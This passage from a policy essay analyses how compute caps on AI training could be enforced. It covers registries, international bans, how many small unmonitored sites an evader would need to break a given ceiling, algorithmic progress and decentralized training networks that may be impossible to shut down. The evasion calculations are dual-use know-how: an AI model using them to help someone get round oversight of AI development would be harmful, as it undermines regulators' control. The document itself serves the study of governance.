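Small sites are impractical on that schedule. Scaling up Rahman's two-year arrangement for 10^26 FLOP would take more than 25,000 nodes and about $20 billion of hardware. Medium-sized sites are much cheaper. Eleven sites of 1,000 H100s each, costing about $550 million, would perform 10^26 FLOP in 4.5 months. A national registry therefore has to cover sites much smaller than the giant data centers, though it need not cover sites with only 16 chips. At 100 H100s per site, the company would need over 100 secret sites and nearly 11,000 chips, and the authority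 could demand the chip sellers' records.

Most companies would find it easier to train the model in another country, which inspections of domestic sites cannot prevent. A government could forbid its own companies to train abroad, but not their foreign competitors. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) argues that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, so lasting restraint of almost any kind requires international verification. A government can therefore enforce a national cap of 10^26 through registered sites and sales records, but the cap could have little effect on the world's most capable models.

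Volunteer networks also limit what a national cap can do. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized projects limit the scale of model that regulation can affect, to the extent that enforcement relies on training happening in large data centers. Covenant-72B used only about 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP, so a regulator with a high cap can ignore such projects for now.

### An international ban with a low ceiling

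The compute ceiling has to be matched to the size of the sites left unmonitored. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in several proposed agreements, including *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, both from 2025. The last column of the table assumes that every site is just below the size limit and runs at 40% of full 8-bit speed for two years, and it excludes the losses from splitting a run.

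| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Sites exempt from licensing or monitoring | Exempt sites needed to break the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Up to 16 H100s | 2 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | Up to about 100 H100s | About 200 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | Up to about 1,000 H100s | About 20 |

Aguirre's ceiling is a thousand times higher than the one in MIRI's draft, but an evader would need only ten times as many sites to break it. The bigger obstacle is the total number of chips. Breaking Aguirre's ceiling would take twenty sites of 1,000 H100s each, about $1 billion of hardware, which only a large company or a state could buy, and such a purchase leaves a trail. Breaking MIRI's would take two sites of 16 chips each, which cost about $1.6 million in total, so companies, universities and wealthy individuals could all afford it.

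Evaders would gain little from distributed training at first, because a rational evader would download an existing model trained above the ceiling and train it further. A single legal site with 16 H100s would exceed the draft agreement's limit on such training in about three months without exchanging data with other sites. Distributed training is therefore only part of the problem with a low ceiling, because the limit on further training depends on the honesty of every small site.

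A ban meant to prevent a catastrophic model has to work every time, unlike an export rule, which can tolerate leaks. A single failure would also be hard to undo. Barnett notes that the largest open models take up about a terabyte, that ordinary training leaves copies on many chips, and that nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but a few chips can run it.

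Rahman argues that a registry, a memory limit, whistleblowers and inspections together restore the authority's ability to monitor distributed training, but does not claim that declared facilities are enough here. MIRI calls it "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep such an operation secret. But these measures work best when the evader needs many chips and many people, and someone who wants 10^24 FLOP doesn't need many of either.

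Barnett, a colleague of Rahman's, is more cautious about the memory limit, saying only that it "might be sufficient". If it is not, Barnett suggests lowering the maximum size of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or giving the task to intelligence agencies. Barnett concedes that a lower size limit would make chip tracking more intrusive and that capable adversaries might defeat the traffic checks. The intelligence option depends on skills that governments do not make public.

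Koopmanschap and Barten are blunter about a regime that cannot find hidden chips. It "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show."

The most sceptical position is that governing AI compute is misguided altogether. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a critic named Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure, which Mueller considers at best unrealistic. The survey is less sceptical, but it warns that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade.

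Mueller's argument overlooks that AI chips come from a few factories, so an authority can track them without policing every computer. But the argument gets stronger as the compute cap falls, and it would be right if a dangerous model needed no more computing power than ordinary machines can supply.

### A fixed cap allows more each year

Barnett cites estimates that developers' improved methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Rahman assumes a factor of 3 for pretraining today and 1.5 under the draft agreement. The agreement's restrictions on research are meant to stop such progress entirely but would probably only slow it.

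The table starts with a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today and shows how long it would be before someone could train an equally capable one with less compute.

| Compute needed | H100s that could supply it in two years | At 1.5× a year | At 3× a year | At 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 2,000 | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 0.6 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | 200 | 11 years | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
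| 10^24 FLOP | 20 | 17 years | 6.3 years | 1.7 years |

The assumption of a constant rate over 17 years is unreliable, and the estimates vary enormously. But even at the slowest of today's rates, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would permit a model as capable as today's best in about six years, and an unregistered site could nearly train it alone. At the end point Barnett describes, a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, and limits on compute would probably be useless.

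If the authority holds the cap steady, it permits more dangerous models every year, but if it lowers the cap to keep pace, it has to find smaller sites. With threefold progress a year, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 10^24 in a little over four years. An authority can enforce the original cap at large sites, but not the lowered one.

Ball draws a different lesson from the same trend. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more startups, so regulators will want to raise it. But developers also learn to train capable models with less compute, so a higher threshold misses some of those models. For example, he notes that much smaller models matched GPT-4's scores on key benchmarks 18 months after its release. Later versions of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, also required a training run to cost more than $100 million to be covered. That condition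 spares small companies by letting the effective compute threshold rise as chips get cheaper, but the drafters of a safety treaty need the opposite.

Ball and Barnett both point out that developers can also make a finished model more capable by running it for longer on each problem, and that a cap on training compute doesn't count this extra computation. Barnett adds that if reaching dangerous capabilities this way takes a lot of hardware, it may be possible only at large sites that inspectors already watch. Controls at declared facilities would then work better for the use of models than for their training.

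### Restricting research on distributed training

To slow the decline, the draft agreement would restrict research that makes AI more capable in general or improves distributed training. Barnett thinks governments would need some such restriction to hold back AI for more than a few months. Published methods are hard to withdraw. Barnett rates advances in distributed training as difficult to reverse and general progress in algorithms as almost impossible.

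To enforce the restriction, governments would track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Barnett considers this plausible because few people can advance the leading methods, so other countries might notice if a government recruited them into a secret program. But researchers can move to countries that do not cooperate, and no state will readily open a classified laboratory to show it has no such program. If AI systems can do the research themselves, interviews will miss much of it.

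A further difficulty is that distributed training is useful for legal work. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo keeps a large run going when chips fail, and Epoch AI notes that companies also want these techniques to reuse older hardware. Ball lists many others who would benefit, including companies short of electricity at any one location, universities that could pool their few hundred chips each, and Chinese developers under export controls. He considers progress very likely when nearly everyone in a field wants a line of research to succeed. He expects attempts to control AI development to drive much of it "into the dark", as the war on drugs did with drugs.

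Ball's comparison is stronger for one country acting alone than for a treaty that most AI powers support. The more serious limit is that the methods needed to break the 10^24 FLOP ceiling are already public, so a restriction that began tomorrow would not make breaking it more expensive. It could prevent further gains, such as optimizers that let hundreds of small nodes work together with little loss, but those matter more to someone who wants 10^25 FLOP or more. The main benefit would come from slowing progress in general. In the table above, cutting the rate from 3 to 1.5 a year delays reaching 10^24 FLOP by more than ten years.

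### Whether sixteen chips is too low

Some readers of the draft agreement think its limit on unregistered sites is needlessly strict. Sixteen H100s running at half of full 16-bit speed would need nearly 2,000 years to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP, one estimate of the compute used in the largest training runs when the draft appeared. These readers argue that allowing 64 chips should be safe because those runs caused no catastrophe. Even if training methods became ten times more efficient, 64 chips would need about 50 years to match them.

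That calculation assumes a site working alone and only a tenfold improvement over the whole period. At threefold progress a year, methods become ten times more efficient in about two years. Chips also run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. The drafters' main answer is that they set the site limit to protect a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, and 64 H100s would pass that ceiling in about eight months, so an evader would not need distributed training.

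The objection is stronger against the ceiling. If governments accepted a ban at 10^25 FLOP, a site of 64 H100s would need more than six years to reach it on its own, so they could leave many more laboratories alone. However, an evader would need only about four such sites, before efficiency losses, to break the ban within two years.

Researchers would bear part of the burden of the lower limit. According to Ball, most universities share a few hundred chips at best, and many of those chips would have to move to declared facilities, though researchers could still use them remotely. Barnett recommends that governments start steering small buyers now toward renting computing power from large data centers, which would leave fewer scattered chips to find later.

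### The case for decentralized AI

People who build decentralized networks see moving chips into a few large data centers as a harm in itself. They want many hardware owners to train jointly owned models that can compete with the largest companies' products. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues estimated that startups in the field had raised about $145 million from investors.

One argument is that if a handful of companies own all the capable models, everyone else depends on their prices and rules, and whole countries may lose economic and political influence. Cheap models with many owners would counter this concentration of power. Epoch AI expects decentralized projects to produce larger open models than would otherwise exist, though these would trail the leading ones.

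Decentralized training may also make more data available. Most models learn from public text, but far more information is in private hands, such as conversations, security camera recordings and readings from cars. Its owners hesitate to hand it to an AI company. In a decentralized run, each participant can train on its own data and share only model updates. Kryś and colleagues think this may give decentralized training an advantage over a single cluster. They think it could produce models better suited to local conditions and help countries cooperate without sending their data abroad.

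The same design can make a model impossible to switch off. In a true peer-to-peer network, no company runs a central server, new members join without anyone's permission, and the network keeps running when a member leaves. No network has fully achieved this, but several developers say it is their goal. Kryś and colleagues report that people in the field recognize the problem but have no clear solution.

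They do not say whether decentralization is good or bad overall. They suggest asking how much it adds to existing risk, and think that governments may not need to intervene if models trained this way stay well behind the leading ones and defenses keep up. A high cap is compatible with that position, because decentralized networks are still far below it. The draft agreement would be much stricter. It treats a network that trains one model as a single cluster, so every participant would have to move its chips into a declared facility. Even INTELLECT-1 used six times the compute at which a run would need approval.
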